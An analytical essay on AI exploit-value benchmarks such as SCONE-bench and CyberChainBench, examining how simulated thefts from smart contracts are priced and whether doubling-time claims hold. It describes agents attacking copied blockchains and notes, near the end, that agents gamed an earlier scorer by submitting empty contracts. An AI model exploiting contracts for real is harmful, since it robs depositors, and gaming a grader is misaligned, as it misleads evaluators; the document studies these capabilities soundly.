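# Does the economic harm of AI cyber capabilities grow with each model generation?

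## What exploit value measures and how it differs from harm

Exploit value is the amount of money an attacker gains by attacking a piece of software. Since 2025, several research groups have used it to score AI models by letting them attack private copies of real financial programs and adding up what they would have stolen. Newer models have mostly scored higher, which raises the worry that the economic harm of AI cyber capabilities grows with each model generation, meaning each round of releases from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether it does depends a good deal on how harm is defined, because exploit value measures only the attacker's gain.

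Most earlier tests reported a success rate, the share of test targets that a model manages to exploit, which is a poor guide to financial harm. If one of ten programs holds $100 million and the other nine are nearly empty, a model that breaks into only those nine has a higher success rate than a model that breaks into only the tenth. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project of the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, built a benchmark called SCONE-bench to address this problem, arguing that a sum of money is more useful to policymakers and engineers than a percentage. On one of its targets, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 exploited the same flaw in simulation, which a success rate would count as one success each. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million because it attacked many more of the places where the flaw exposed money.

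The same gap can appear across a whole test set. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran agents against 200 past attacks and scored each attempt by its extraction ratio, which is the agent's takings divided by the original attacker's, capped at 100%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly equal average ratios, 43.3% and 43.7%, but GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million and GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million. A few very rich targets probably explain the difference, since the median theft across the full collection was $49,000 and the mean was $2.1 million. The dollar total therefore shows differences that the average ratio hides, but a single success on a rich target can also change the total substantially.

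### Vulnerabilities, exploits and agents

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example in Lunary, a commercial platform for AI developers. The code did not check whether a user had the right to delete a project, so one customer could delete another customer's project.

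An exploit is working code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability to gain something. Many tests do not require one. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof-of-concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, and that an attacker may still be unable to do damage with it.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. The NCSC, the British government's cyber security centre, stresses that an attacker with a zero-day can expect the target to be vulnerable, since no fix exists. Most benchmarks instead use old, public vulnerabilities, so the tester knows there is a flaw and can check the answer.

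A language model on its own only turns text into text. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent takes a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and starts again. An AI agent is a model running in such a loop. The scaffold, which many writers call a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a budget.

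A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. Security firms publish detailed accounts of attacks, and a model trained on an account of a theft may reproduce the theft without working out how to do it. Testers who want to rule this out use a post-cutoff set, which contains only targets that attackers first hit after the cutoff.

### Why smart contracts have a price

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers maintain together. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds without human approval. Smart contracts run exchanges and lending markets. They routinely secure more than $100 billion in assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026).

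A smart contract holds money directly, so a successful exploit transfers tokens that have a market price, and nobody has to estimate what the flaw would have led to. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) contrasts thefts from smart contracts, which are usually instant and final, with traditional bugs, whose effects an owner can often contain or roll back.

The code is public too, so an agent can study a target without breaking into anything first. Of the 541 past attacks that Huang and colleagues collected, 79% involved contracts with published source code. In the rest, only the bytecode, the low-level form that the machine runs, was public, so an agent has to work from a rough reconstruction of the source code.

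Exploit value can be measured exactly because blockchain transactions can be replayed. Given the same starting state and the same transactions, every computer on the network gets the same result, so a tester can copy the blockchain as it stood just before a real attack and give the copy to an agent. Huang and colleagues run the agent's exploit on the copy, so no real money moves. They trace every token that changes hands and convert the tokens to dollars at the rates of the exchanges on the copied chain, dropping cases where a token has no quotable price.

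EVMbench, a smart contract benchmark that OpenAI built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, reports exploit results as percentages rather than dollars. It places contracts on a clean local chain instead of a copy of the real one. GPT-5 scored 33.3%, and GPT-5.3-Codex, released about six months later, scored 71.0%. That is a large gain in skill at the task, but it has no dollar equivalent because the test chain does not carry the real chain's balances.

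A flaw in a web browser holds no money, so what an attacker gains from it depends on whose computer is attacked and what the attacker does next. The same kind of flaw in a hospital's records system might lead to stolen files, a week of cancelled operations, or nothing, if the hospital installs the update in time. Xiao and colleagues say that pricing such a flaw takes speculative modelling of knock-on effects, numbers of users and repair costs. Timing makes pricing harder still, because an exploit loses value as more device owners install the update. In a June 2026 post, Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to vulnerabilities that are already public but patched by only some device owners.

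Researchers who test ordinary software therefore measure how far an attack gets. Cheng and colleagues report on ExploitBench, which breaks an attack on the engine behind the Chrome browser into 16 separate capabilities, up to running any code the attacker chooses. They also report on ExploitGym, where the agent must run unauthorized code and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The results of these tests can't be converted into dollar amounts.

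Bug bounties, the rewards that organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, come closest to putting a price on a flaw. Zhang and colleagues use the 40 bounties in BountyBench, which range from $10 to $30,485, to attach a value to each task. But a bounty is what an organisation was willing to pay for a report, which may be far from what an attack would have cost. For example, a small company might pay $200 for a report of a flaw that could wipe out its customers' data.

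### Five quantities

Discussions of AI and cybercrime often conflate several different sums. For example, suppose a lending contract holds $50 million in deposits and has a flaw that exposes only one pool of funds. An agent exploits the flaw on a private copy of the blockchain and takes $600,000.

The attacker did not know which contract had a flaw, so they ran the agent on 11,000 contracts at $50 each. Only this one yielded anything, and the search cost $550,000 of the takings. When the attacker tries the exploit for real, the operators notice the first withdrawal and freeze the contract, and depositors lose $5,000. The contract then stays shut for three weeks while the operators pay for repairs and a new audit, and businesses that kept their cash there miss payments.

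| Quantity | What it counts | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Value held by the target | All funds in the contract | $50,000,000 |
| Simulated revenue | What the agent's exploit takes on a private copy, before costs | $600,000 |
| Profit | Simulated revenue minus the cost of all runs, including those that found nothing | $50,000 |
| Recorded loss | Money that victims lost in the real incident | $5,000 |
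| Wider harm | Downtime, repairs and damage to people who depended on the service | $2,000,000 |

All five figures describe one flaw in one program, yet the largest is 10,000 times the smallest. They don't shrink steadily down the list, since the wider harm here is 400 times the recorded loss. If the attacker had lost interest, the recorded loss would have been zero, but the simulated revenue would still be $600,000. Harm can also occur without any measured exploit value. A thief who steals the operators' password could empty the whole contract, and an exploit benchmark would not count the loss, because such benchmarks can leave out this kind of theft. Xiao and colleagues, for example, exclude stolen keys and tricks played on people from their test set.

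In October 2025, the same researchers ran agents against copies of 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known vulnerabilities. The agents found two zero-days, together worth $3,694 in simulated revenue. Running GPT-5 once over all the contracts cost $3,476 in model fees, or about $1.22 per contract, which would leave a profit of $218 before wages.

In the real contracts, an anonymous well-meaning hacker rescued the funds exposed by the larger flaw and returned them to their owners. An attacker working independently found the smaller flaw four days after the agents did and took about $1,000. The recorded loss was therefore about a quarter of the simulated revenue, and no AI agent in the experiment caused it. Xiao and colleagues give no figure for the wider harm.

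The larger flaw also shows how much a dollar score depends on the target. It was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test. The same exploit, requiring the same skill, could have brought in nearly $19,000 in June, when far more money was available to trade against the token. Across their benchmark, the researchers found almost no relation between the complexity of a contract's code and how much an exploit of it earned. The earnings depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time.

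Huang and colleagues call their $57.4 million "exploit profit", but the figure is simulated revenue, since they report the cost of running the model separately, at $2.39 per case. Subtracting that cost would still not give an attacker's profit, because the benchmark's targets are contracts that somebody has already robbed, and a real attacker would also have to pay to search contracts with no exploitable flaw.

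Three models together took up to $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Xiao and colleagues call this a "concrete lower bound" on the economic harm that such capabilities could enable, which is their boldest claim for the measure. They reason that the full potential must be larger because smart contracts are only one part of all software and attacks elsewhere draw on much the same skills.

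Exploit value seems right as a lower bound on what agents could steal when someone points them at a vulnerable contract, but that differs from the harm they would add. Human thieves had already robbed every contract in the test, so an AI thief who got there first would mostly have changed who ended up with the money. The agents also worked on frozen copies of the contracts, with no rival thieves and no owner watching.

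### Two readings of the question

Asking whether the harm grows with each generation can mean asking whether each new release can steal more in a test. A tester can answer that, at least in principle, by keeping the targets and budget fixed, changing the model, and comparing the simulated revenue. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported $35 million in simulated revenue for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 12 contracts from after the models' cutoffs, about 75% more than the next-best model they tested.

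Even this reading depends on the set-up. Peng and colleagues tested agents on 22 real incidents from after mid-February 2026. The agents got no hints and had to gather the necessary tokens themselves. The best agent spotted 65% of the vulnerabilities, but none of the 110 pairings of an agent with an incident produced a complete exploit, at a time when widely reported EVMbench scores exceeded 70%. The runs ended in early March 2026, before Mythos Preview, which exploited all 12 of its targets, so the lack of complete exploits reflects the models and conditions of that time more than any lasting limit.

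The question can also be about whether the world loses more money after each release. Benchmarks can't answer that. It requires recorded losses from before and after the release, and an estimate of what thieves would have taken anyway, because coin prices and the number of active criminals change over the same months. Simulated revenue can easily rise without a matching rise in losses. Mythos Preview had the highest simulated revenue in that comparison, but Anthropic held it back from general release and gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so most criminals could not simply sign up to use it. Losses could also rise in a year with no new release if thieves got better at using existing models.

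An agent adds to total losses only if it reaches money that human thieves would have missed, reaches it before the owners repair the flaw, or lets people steal who previously lacked the skill. The two zero-days of October 2025 are a small test of this. A human attacker found one of them within four days without the agents' help, so an AI thief could have taken about $1,000 from that contract only a few days earlier.

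## How SCONE-bench prices exploits and what successive models earned

The claim that AI exploit value doubles every month or so comes from SCONE-bench. Xiao and colleagues published the first edition in December 2025, and Cheng and colleagues ran a second edition with new targets in May 2026. Both editions score each model in dollars, so the meaning of the doubling depends on how the testers calculate the amount.

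### One run

The targets come from DefiHackLabs, a public collection of past smart contract attacks, each with a script that reproduces it. Xiao and colleagues took 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025 on the Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base blockchains. To keep only attacks on code, they used three language models to classify each case from its script and web searches, and people decided the cases where the models' answers differed. The three models also identified which contract addresses contained the flaw.

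For each run, the test software opens a sealed-off environment containing a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen past block, or batch of transactions. The software gives the agent the target contract's source code, the token balances involved, the current values of the contract's internal variables and details of the exchanges where its tokens trade. The agent has a file editor and a command line, with standard programs for building and testing smart contracts and one that finds the best route for swapping one token for another.

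The agent then has 60 minutes to find a vulnerability and write a script that leaves whoever runs it with more of the chain's native token, the currency used to pay the chain's fees (ether on Ethereum, BNB on Binance Smart Chain). It can test the script on the copy and revise it as often as time allows. The run ends early if the agent stops using its tools.

Afterwards the test software runs the final script and checks the balance. The attempt succeeds if the balance has grown by at least 0.1 token, or $300 if ether trades at $3,000. Xiao and colleagues set this threshold to exclude tiny arbitrage trades, which profit from price differences between exchanges without using any flaw. Only native tokens count, so an agent that drains another token has to sell it on the copied exchanges, where a large sale pushes the price down. The score is therefore closer to the cash a thief would end up with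 than to the listed price of the stolen tokens.

The researchers convert the gain to dollars using the token's exchange rate on the day of the real attack, from the price service CoinGecko. A gain of 200 ether counts as $600,000 if ether cost $3,000 that day, and as $300,000 if it cost $1,500. Part of the difference in dollar value between two targets therefore comes from coin prices.

Each model gets eight attempts at each target and keeps its best result, a rule called Best@8. The model's simulated revenue is the sum of those best results. The rule suits this kind of theft fairly well, because a real attacker can also rehearse on a private copy and carry out only the script that works, so failed attempts cost only model fees. It would be less realistic for a break-in at a company, where a failed attempt might alert the owner. Xiao and colleagues also compared smaller numbers of attempts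 and found that extra attempts helped recent models less than they had helped models from a year earlier. They think newer models find a good approach sooner.

### What the starting balance assumes

Every agent begins with 1,000,000 native tokens, worth $3 billion at $3,000 per ether. The score includes only what the agent gains beyond that balance, but the balance gives it far more working capital than almost any thief has.

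Capital matters because many attacks on exchanges and lending contracts begin with a large trade, for example to move a token price that another contract relies on. Real attackers often get the money through a flash loan, which a lending contract grants without collateral if the borrower repays it within the same transaction. With the starting balance, the model is in effect an attacker who can always raise enough money for free, without writing the part of the script that borrows and repays it.

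Giving the agent starting funds probably changes little for a small exploit, because flash loans are cheap. It could change a lot for an exploit that needs more money than the lenders have. Suppose an attack yields $300,000 but requires a $400 million trade, and the lending contracts on that chain hold only $50 million. SCONE-bench would record $300,000, while a real thief might get nothing. Peng and colleagues did not assume these funds and made their agents gather the necessary tokens themselves.

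### What dollars capture on FPC

GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same target, FPC, which is named after a token with a flaw. People trade such tokens through liquidity pools, which hold two tokens and let anyone swap one for the other. Draining a single pool is enough to pass the test. Xiao and colleagues describe Opus 4.5 as more systematic, attacking every pool that listed the vulnerable token and other tokens with the same flaw in their code.

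Opus 4.5's dollar score is about three times GPT-5's, though the two would have equal success rates. This seems right for measuring what a thief could gain, since noticing that there is more to take increases the profit. The extraction ratio that Huang and colleagues use would not fully reflect this difference either, because it is capped at 100%.

However, one contract can greatly change the total score. The $2.4 million difference between the two FPC runs is more than half of what the best agents took from the entire post-cutoff set.

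### The December 2025 edition

Xiao and colleagues ran ten models on all 405 contracts. The models exploited 207 of them (51.1%), counting any contract that at least one model exploited, for $550.1 million in simulated revenue. That revenue total is the largest number in the post but the least informative about progress, because it pools results from ten models and includes many attacks that the models could have read about in training.

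The post-cutoff set has 34 contracts, all attacked after March 1, 2025. Together, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 19 of them (55.9%) for at most $4.6 million. The researchers got this figure by adding up the largest sum any model took from each contract, so no single model earned $4.6 million. Opus 4.5's training data ran later than the others', so for that model the researchers counted only the 20 contracts attacked after June 1, 2025. It exploited 13 of them for $3.7 million.

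Some news reports give a higher figure for Opus 4.5. The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* reported that it exploited 17 of 34 contracts, for $4.5 million, and Gizmodo reported the same result with a March 2025 cutoff. The post now uses the June cutoff, which removes 14 contracts from the test set and lowers the result by four exploited contracts and about $0.8 million.

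The success rates were similar, at 51.1% on all 405 contracts and 55.9% on the 34 post-cutoff ones. If the models had mostly been reciting published accounts of old attacks, they should have done clearly better on the full set. The similar rates are only mild evidence against recitation, because the older contracts may have been harder. The average yield per exploited contract differed much more, at about $2.7 million on the full set and about $240,000 on the post-cutoff set.

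Xiao and colleagues generalize too far when they conclude that current agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 on their own. The 34 contracts are only cases that DefiHackLabs recorded and the researchers judged to be within an agent's reach. Carrying out half of the attacks also would not mean taking half of the money. In November 2025, a single attacker took over $120 million from the exchange Balancer, about 26 times what the agents took from the whole post-cutoff set.

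The rise over time is more striking. According to the same post, agents a year earlier could exploit only 2% of the post-cutoff contracts, for about $5,000. One contract out of 34 would be 2.9%, so the 2% presumably represents one small success.

### How the doubling time comes out of the totals

Xiao and colleagues plotted each model's simulated revenue on the post-cutoff set against its release date, with revenue on a logarithmic scale. If revenue grows at a constant rate, the points on such a plot lie along a straight line:

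log₂ R(t) = a + t/D

Here R(t) is the simulated revenue of a model released in month t, a is the height of the line at month zero, and D is the doubling time in months. When t grows by D, the right-hand side grows by one, which doubles R(t) because the logarithm is base 2. Fitting the line means choosing the a and D that bring it closest to the points for all the models.

The two endpoints that the researchers give, $5,000 and $4.6 million a year apart, are enough for a rough check:

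log₂(4,600,000 / 5,000) = log₂ 920 ≈ 9.8 doublings

D ≈ 12 months / 9.8 ≈ 1.2 months

The published figure is 1.3 months. The small difference is unsurprising, because the fit also uses the models in between and because $4.6 million is the combined total for three models. The same calculation with the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 earned alone gives 9.5 doublings and a doubling time D of 1.26 months.

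The doubling time depends on the ratio between scores, so a small dollar change to a low early score can affect it more than a much larger change to a high later score. Lowering the score of Opus 4.5 from $4.5 million to $3.7 million removes less than a third of a doubling, and Gizmodo was already quoting a doubling time of 1.3 months when the higher score was current. But if the single early success had been on a contract worth $50,000 instead of $5,000, the endpoints would give a doubling time of 1.8 months. A model that stole nothing can't be plotted on the logarithmic scale, since zero has no logarithm.

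The researchers used a bootstrap to put a 90% confidence band around the line. They drew a new list of models at random from the original list, allowing repeats, refitted the line, and repeated this many times. The band therefore reflects how much the trend depends on which models are in the sample. It does not account for which 34 contracts thieves happened to attack that year, because every redraw uses the same contracts.

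With a doubling time of 1.3 months, a model released three months after its predecessor would earn about five times as much. This holds only on average and only for models near the frontier, since a company may release a smaller, cheaper model after a stronger one.

### The May 2026 edition

By May 2026 the newest models had been trained on data from much of 2025, so Cheng and colleagues replaced the targets with 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026, again from DefiHackLabs. They kept Best@8 and the conversion at the historical exchange rate. Their published chart covers Anthropic models released over the previous year.

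Claude Mythos Preview earned $35 million, $15 million more than the next model. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gap largely to Mythos Preview being the only model that exploited all 12 targets. No other model exploited the target Makina in any of eight attempts, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only other model to exploit Truebit.

The researchers give two doubling times for revenue, 1.1 months for the models before Opus 4.5 and 0.7 months for the models since. Revenue that doubles every 1.3 months grows about 600-fold in a year. The factor is about 1,900 at 1.1 months and about 145,000 at 0.7 months.

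| | December 2025 edition | May 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Post-cutoff targets | 34 (20 for Opus 4.5) | 12 |
| Date of the attacks | After March 1, 2025 (June 1 for Opus 4.5) | After January 1, 2026 |
| Headline revenue | $4.6 million, best of three models on each target | $35 million, Mythos Preview alone |
| Targets exploited | 19 | 12 |
| Average per exploited target | About $240,000 | About $2.9 million |
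| Doubling time | 1.3 months | 1.1 months before Opus 4.5, 0.7 months since |

The $4.6 million and $35 million totals come from different contracts, so comparing them directly doesn't give a reliable measure of growth. The exploited targets in the second edition yielded about 12 times as much each as those in the first. Mythos Preview may have exploited its targets better, but some of the increase is surely because the 2026 contracts held more money. The two totals alone don't show how much each factor contributed. The first total also combines the best results of three models, while the second comes from only one.

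Joining the two points understates the growth rate. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025 and Mythos Preview about four and a half months later, in April 2026. Going from $4.6 million to $35 million takes 2.9 doublings, which implies a doubling time of about 1.5 months. Cheng and colleagues report 0.7 months for the same period, about twice as fast, from running successive Anthropic models on the same 12 targets. If Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview both lie near that fitted line, Opus 4.5 would have taken only about half a million dollars from the 2026 targets, compared with the $3.7 million it took from its 20 targets of 2025, because the contracts were different.

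Cheng and colleagues attribute a figure of 1.1 months to the original post for the models before Opus 4.5, but the post gives 1.3 months, and they do not explain the difference. They most likely refitted the line to their new chart, which has different targets and leaves out models from other companies. The new chart also covers only about half a year of releases before Opus 4.5, while the December fit covered a full year. Any of these changes could move the slope by 0.2 months. They may also have misremembered the earlier post. Either way, the 1.1-month figure shouldn't be read as a revised measurement of the same quantity.

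The 0.7-month figure needs caution for a similar reason. The line is fitted to only the handful of models Anthropic released between Opus 4.5 and May 2026, a period of less than half a year, so one unusually strong model at the end, such as Mythos Preview, can make it much steeper.

### Why revenue rose, and what would stop it

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise to better agentic capabilities, meaning the ability to use tools, recover from errors and carry out long tasks. According to Cheng and colleagues, the later gains came from newer models both exploiting more of the targets and getting more money out of a given exploit.

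A rough version of the same split is possible for the December numbers. If the early $5,000 came from one contract, the number of exploited contracts rose from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. The average amount taken per exploited contract rose from $5,000 to about $240,000, or 5.6 doublings. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the growth therefore came from larger amounts taken per contract.

An agent can take more money by draining a contract more thoroughly, as Opus 4.5 did on FPC, or by exploiting a richer contract. Thoroughness can triple the takings, as it did on FPC, but the average rose by a factor of 48, so most of the increase probably reflects which contracts the agents exploited. Exploiting more contracts takes skill, but Xiao and colleagues compared revenue with code complexity and found that richer contracts were no harder to exploit. A model that exploits one more contract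 may gain $2,000 or $3 million, depending on the contract. The researchers' explanation plausibly accounts for the rising number of successes, but it explains the size of the dollar increase less well.

Xiao and colleagues expected the doubling to level off eventually. Five months later, Cheng and colleagues still expected this but noted that the plateau had evidently not arrived. On their own test set, though, it must be close, because Mythos Preview has already exploited all 12 targets. A later model can score higher only by taking more money from the same contracts, and the total is limited to what they held on the day the testers copied them. The December set, by contrast, still had 15 contracts that none of the three leading models had exploited.

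New targets would raise the ceiling, but their total value is limited too. At 0.7 months per doubling, $35 million would pass $100 billion in about eight months, and OpenAI estimates that all smart contracts together secure only somewhat more than $100 billion in assets. The 0.7-month rate can therefore describe a few months of releases but can't be used to forecast the next year or two. When the dollar total flattens, it may be because no money is left to take, even though the models keep getting better at finding flaws.

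### Later models

The published SCONE-bench results stop at Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the company's report on its pre-release tests, gives results on four cyber benchmarks but not on SCONE-bench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, don't include a SCONE-bench result either. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no published score for Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

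Other tests suggest how the series might have continued. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, released about two months after Mythos Preview, as only modestly ahead of it in skills such as exploit development. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, for example, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%. If the amount taken had kept doubling every 0.7 months, Mythos 5 would have taken more than seven times as much as Mythos Preview, or over $250 million. The Firefox percentages don't convert into dollars, and a small gain in skill can be enough to exploit one contract that holds a lot of money, but they give no sign of a sevenfold jump.

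A newer model is not always more capable. Anthropic reports that Opus 5, released six weeks after Mythos 5, is substantially worse at exploiting vulnerabilities, so it would probably have earned less on SCONE-bench.

Testing the newest models on the existing targets would no longer be very informative, because their training data may include accounts of the 12 attacks. The data runs to May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Mythos 5.1. Cheng and colleagues also publicly released the dataset and test software in May. A third edition would need contracts that thieves attacked after mid-2026, and the testers would have to run Mythos Preview on those contracts too, to link the new totals to the old.

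## How far a few large contracts drive the trend

A model's simulated revenue is a sum over the contracts in the test. Each contract contributes a product of three numbers:

R = Σᵢ sᵢ · Vᵢ · eᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if the model exploits contract i and 0 if it doesn't, Vᵢ is the amount the real attacker took, and eᵢ is the extraction ratio. An eᵢ above 1 means the model took more than the real attacker did.

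The success term s and the extraction ratio e depend mostly on the model, although more time, better tools and extra attempts also raise them. The value V depends on how much money people had put into the target contract and what the coins were worth that day. Two models tested on the same contracts face the same values, so V alone can't make one outscore the other. But V determines how much each improvement in s or e adds to the score.

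GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded on the contract FPC, so they differ only in e. *Burned by Design*, by the security firm Verichains, puts the real loss at about $4.6 million. GPT-5's $1.12 million is therefore an extraction ratio of 24%, and Opus 4.5's $3.5 million is a ratio of 76%. Huang and colleagues cap the ratio at 100%, which would not have hidden this difference because the cap only affects cases where an agent takes more than the original thief.

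### Two contracts in the 2025 set

FPC and a second contract, WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million that Xiao and colleagues report for the post-cutoff set. The other 17 exploited contracts total about $370,000, an average of $22,000 each. FPC alone accounts for $3.5 million of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million, and the model's 12 other successful exploits brought in about $200,000 combined.

WebKeyDAO probably also accounts for most of the correction to Opus 4.5's score, from the $4.5 million that Gizmodo reported to $3.7 million. WebKeyDAO was attacked in March 2025, so it was excluded when the researchers moved that model's cutoff to June. If FPC made up $3.5 million of the 92%, WebKeyDAO made up about $0.7 million, nearly all of the $0.8 million reduction.

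Contracts that yield more money don't appear to take more skill to exploit. In 48 contracts that attackers hit after January 1, 2025, Xiao and colleagues found only a weak link between money and code complexity. This was true for every measure of complexity they tried, including the number of lines, the number of functions and the depth of nesting. The correlation coefficient r, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when two quantities have no straight-line relation, was between -0.02 and -0.10. The square of r is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which here is at most 1%. The time between a contract's launch and the attack on it was also only weakly related to the money, with an r of 0.195, or -0.042 when both quantities are on logarithmic scales.

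The sample of 48 contracts is too small to rule out a modest relation between complexity and money lost: the correlation is -0.10, with a 95% confidence interval of about -0.37 to 0.19. Complexity is also an imperfect proxy for difficulty, since a short contract can contain a subtle flaw. Still, the sample shows no sign that losses rise with difficulty. One of the 48 contracts, Resupply, lost $9.6 million. If an agent had taken that much from one more contract in the post-cutoff set, the $4.6 million total would have roughly tripled.

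The simplest check on a trend like this is to leave out one contract and recompute. Without FPC, the later endpoint of the 2025 trend falls from $4.6 million to $1.1 million:

log₂(1,100,000 / 5,000) ≈ 7.8 doublings

D ≈ 12 months / 7.8 ≈ 1.5 months

| What counts | Early score | Late score | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contracts | $5,000 | $4.6 million | 1.2 months |
| Without FPC | $5,000 | $1.1 million | 1.5 months |
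| Without FPC and WebKeyDAO | $5,000 | $370,000 | 1.9 months |
| Number of exploited contracts | 1 | 19 | 2.8 months |

This assumes that the early $5,000 came from neither of the two rich contracts, which seems likely given how small it is. Those two contracts clearly don't account for the whole trend, because the number of exploited contracts, which doesn't depend on how much money each one holds, also grows quickly. But the pace depends heavily on what is counted. Revenue that doubles every 1.2 months grows about 1,000-fold in a year, while a count that doubles every 2.8 months grows about 20-fold.

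### What the confidence band leaves out

Both editions of SCONE-bench draw a confidence band around the trend line by resampling pairs of a model and its revenue. Suppose that four models, released three months apart, run on the same set of contracts, one of which is rich:

| Release month | From the rich contract | From all the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
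| 6 | $600,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| 9 | $2,800,000 | $400,000 | $3,200,000 |

The total quadruples every three months, so the doubling time is 1.5 months. The four points lie exactly on a line, and any redraw with at least two different models gives the same line. The band would therefore have no width, as if the doubling time were certain. But removing the rich contract lengthens the doubling time from 1.5 to 3.0 months. Resampling the models can't reveal this because every total includes the rich contract.

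A large contract can also make progress look slower than it is. If all four models had taken $2.8 million from one contract, the total would have risen only from $2.85 million to $3.2 million in nine months, even though the amount taken from all the other contracts had grown eightfold.

A tester could instead resample the contracts and recompute each model's total. When 12 contracts are drawn with replacement from a list of 12, any given contract has about a 35% chance of being left out, (11/12)¹², and a 26% chance of appearing at least twice. The resulting band would therefore reflect some trend lines that omit the richest contract and others that count it more than once. For the 2025 set, where two contracts hold 92% of the money, that band would almost certainly be much wider than the published one.

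### Truebit and Makina in 2026

Cheng and colleagues used a set of only 12 contracts in May 2026, so a single contract can matter even more. Two contracts separated the models. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited Truebit, and only Mythos Preview exploited Makina.

Their post gives no dollar value for either contract, but the amounts stolen in the real attacks are a reasonable substitute. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) puts the Truebit loss at 8,535 ether, or $26.44 million. *Makina Incident Analysis*, by the blockchain security firm CertiK, puts the Makina loss at 1,299 ether, or about $4.13 million. The Block's *Makina Finance suffers $5 million stablecoin pool exploit* (2026), published on the day of the theft, gives a somewhat higher figure of roughly $5 million.

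If Mythos Preview took as much from these two contracts as the thieves did, Truebit supplied about three quarters of its $35 million, Makina another 12%, and the other ten contracts about $4.4 million together. The second-placed model took $20 million. It could hardly have taken that much from those ten contracts without Truebit, so it was presumably Opus 4.7. If it took no more from the ten than Mythos Preview did, between $15.6 million and $20 million of its revenue came from Truebit.

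| Contracts counted | Mythos Preview | Next model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | $35 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| Without Makina | $30.9 million | $20 million | $10.9 million |
| Without Truebit | $8.6 million | $0 to $4.4 million | $4.1 to $8.6 million |

These figures cast doubt on Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the gap, which is that only Mythos Preview exploited every target. Makina, the one contract that no other model exploited, accounts for only about $4 million of the $15 million gap. Even if Opus 4.7 had earned nothing outside Truebit, more than $6 million of the gap would have to come from Mythos Preview taking more money from Truebit than Opus 4.7 did. The estimate would change if Mythos Preview had left much of Truebit's money behind, or had taken far more from Makina than the thief did.

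Without Truebit, Mythos Preview still leads, with a total about twice that of the next model or more. The doubling time is more sensitive to removing large contracts. The published figure of 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5 implies that Opus 4.5 took roughly $500,000 from these contracts, none of it from Truebit or Makina. Growth from $500,000 to $35 million in four and a half months gives a doubling time of 0.73 months. Without Truebit, the end point falls to $8.6 million and the doubling time rises to 1.1 months. Without Truebit and Makina, the doubling time is 1.4 months.

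The 1.1 months matches the figure Cheng and colleagues report for the models before Opus 4.5. So the apparent acceleration since then may be due to one contract, though this is a rough calculation from two endpoints, one of which is an estimate.

### The same comparison on 200 contracts

A larger test should depend less on any one target, and CyberChainBench is the largest that reports dollar amounts for successive models. Huang and colleagues started with 690 attack scripts from DefiHackLabs, the collection that SCONE-bench also uses. They removed duplicates and incidents they could not resolve, leaving 541 attacks on nine blockchains. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each case with the type of flaw and the function (a named block of code) that contained it. People then checked all 541 cases and corrected 141 inconsistencies.

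For the exploit test, the researchers use 200 of these cases and tell the agent the type of flaw and which function contains it, so they can measure how well it writes exploits without penalising it for failing to find the flaw. SCONE-bench agents have to find the flaw themselves, so s has a narrower meaning in the exploit test.

The agent has 30 minutes, during which it can read the contract's code, look up stored values on the copied blockchain and submit any number of attack scripts to a tool that calculates the profit from the token transfers. The researchers instruct the agent to increase the scale of a working attack until the profit stops growing, and they count only its best attempt. An earlier version of the scoring gave partial credit for code that merely compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty contracts. The researchers used access without safety filters where developers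 offered it.

The results for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models were:

| Model | Simulated revenue | Average extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $9.2 million | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | $25.3 million | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.5 | $57.4 million | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $24.2 million | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $45.5 million | 0.42 |

The claim in one passage of the paper that Opus 4.7 made the highest profit is a mistake, since GPT-5.5's profit is higher in both the results table and a later passage.

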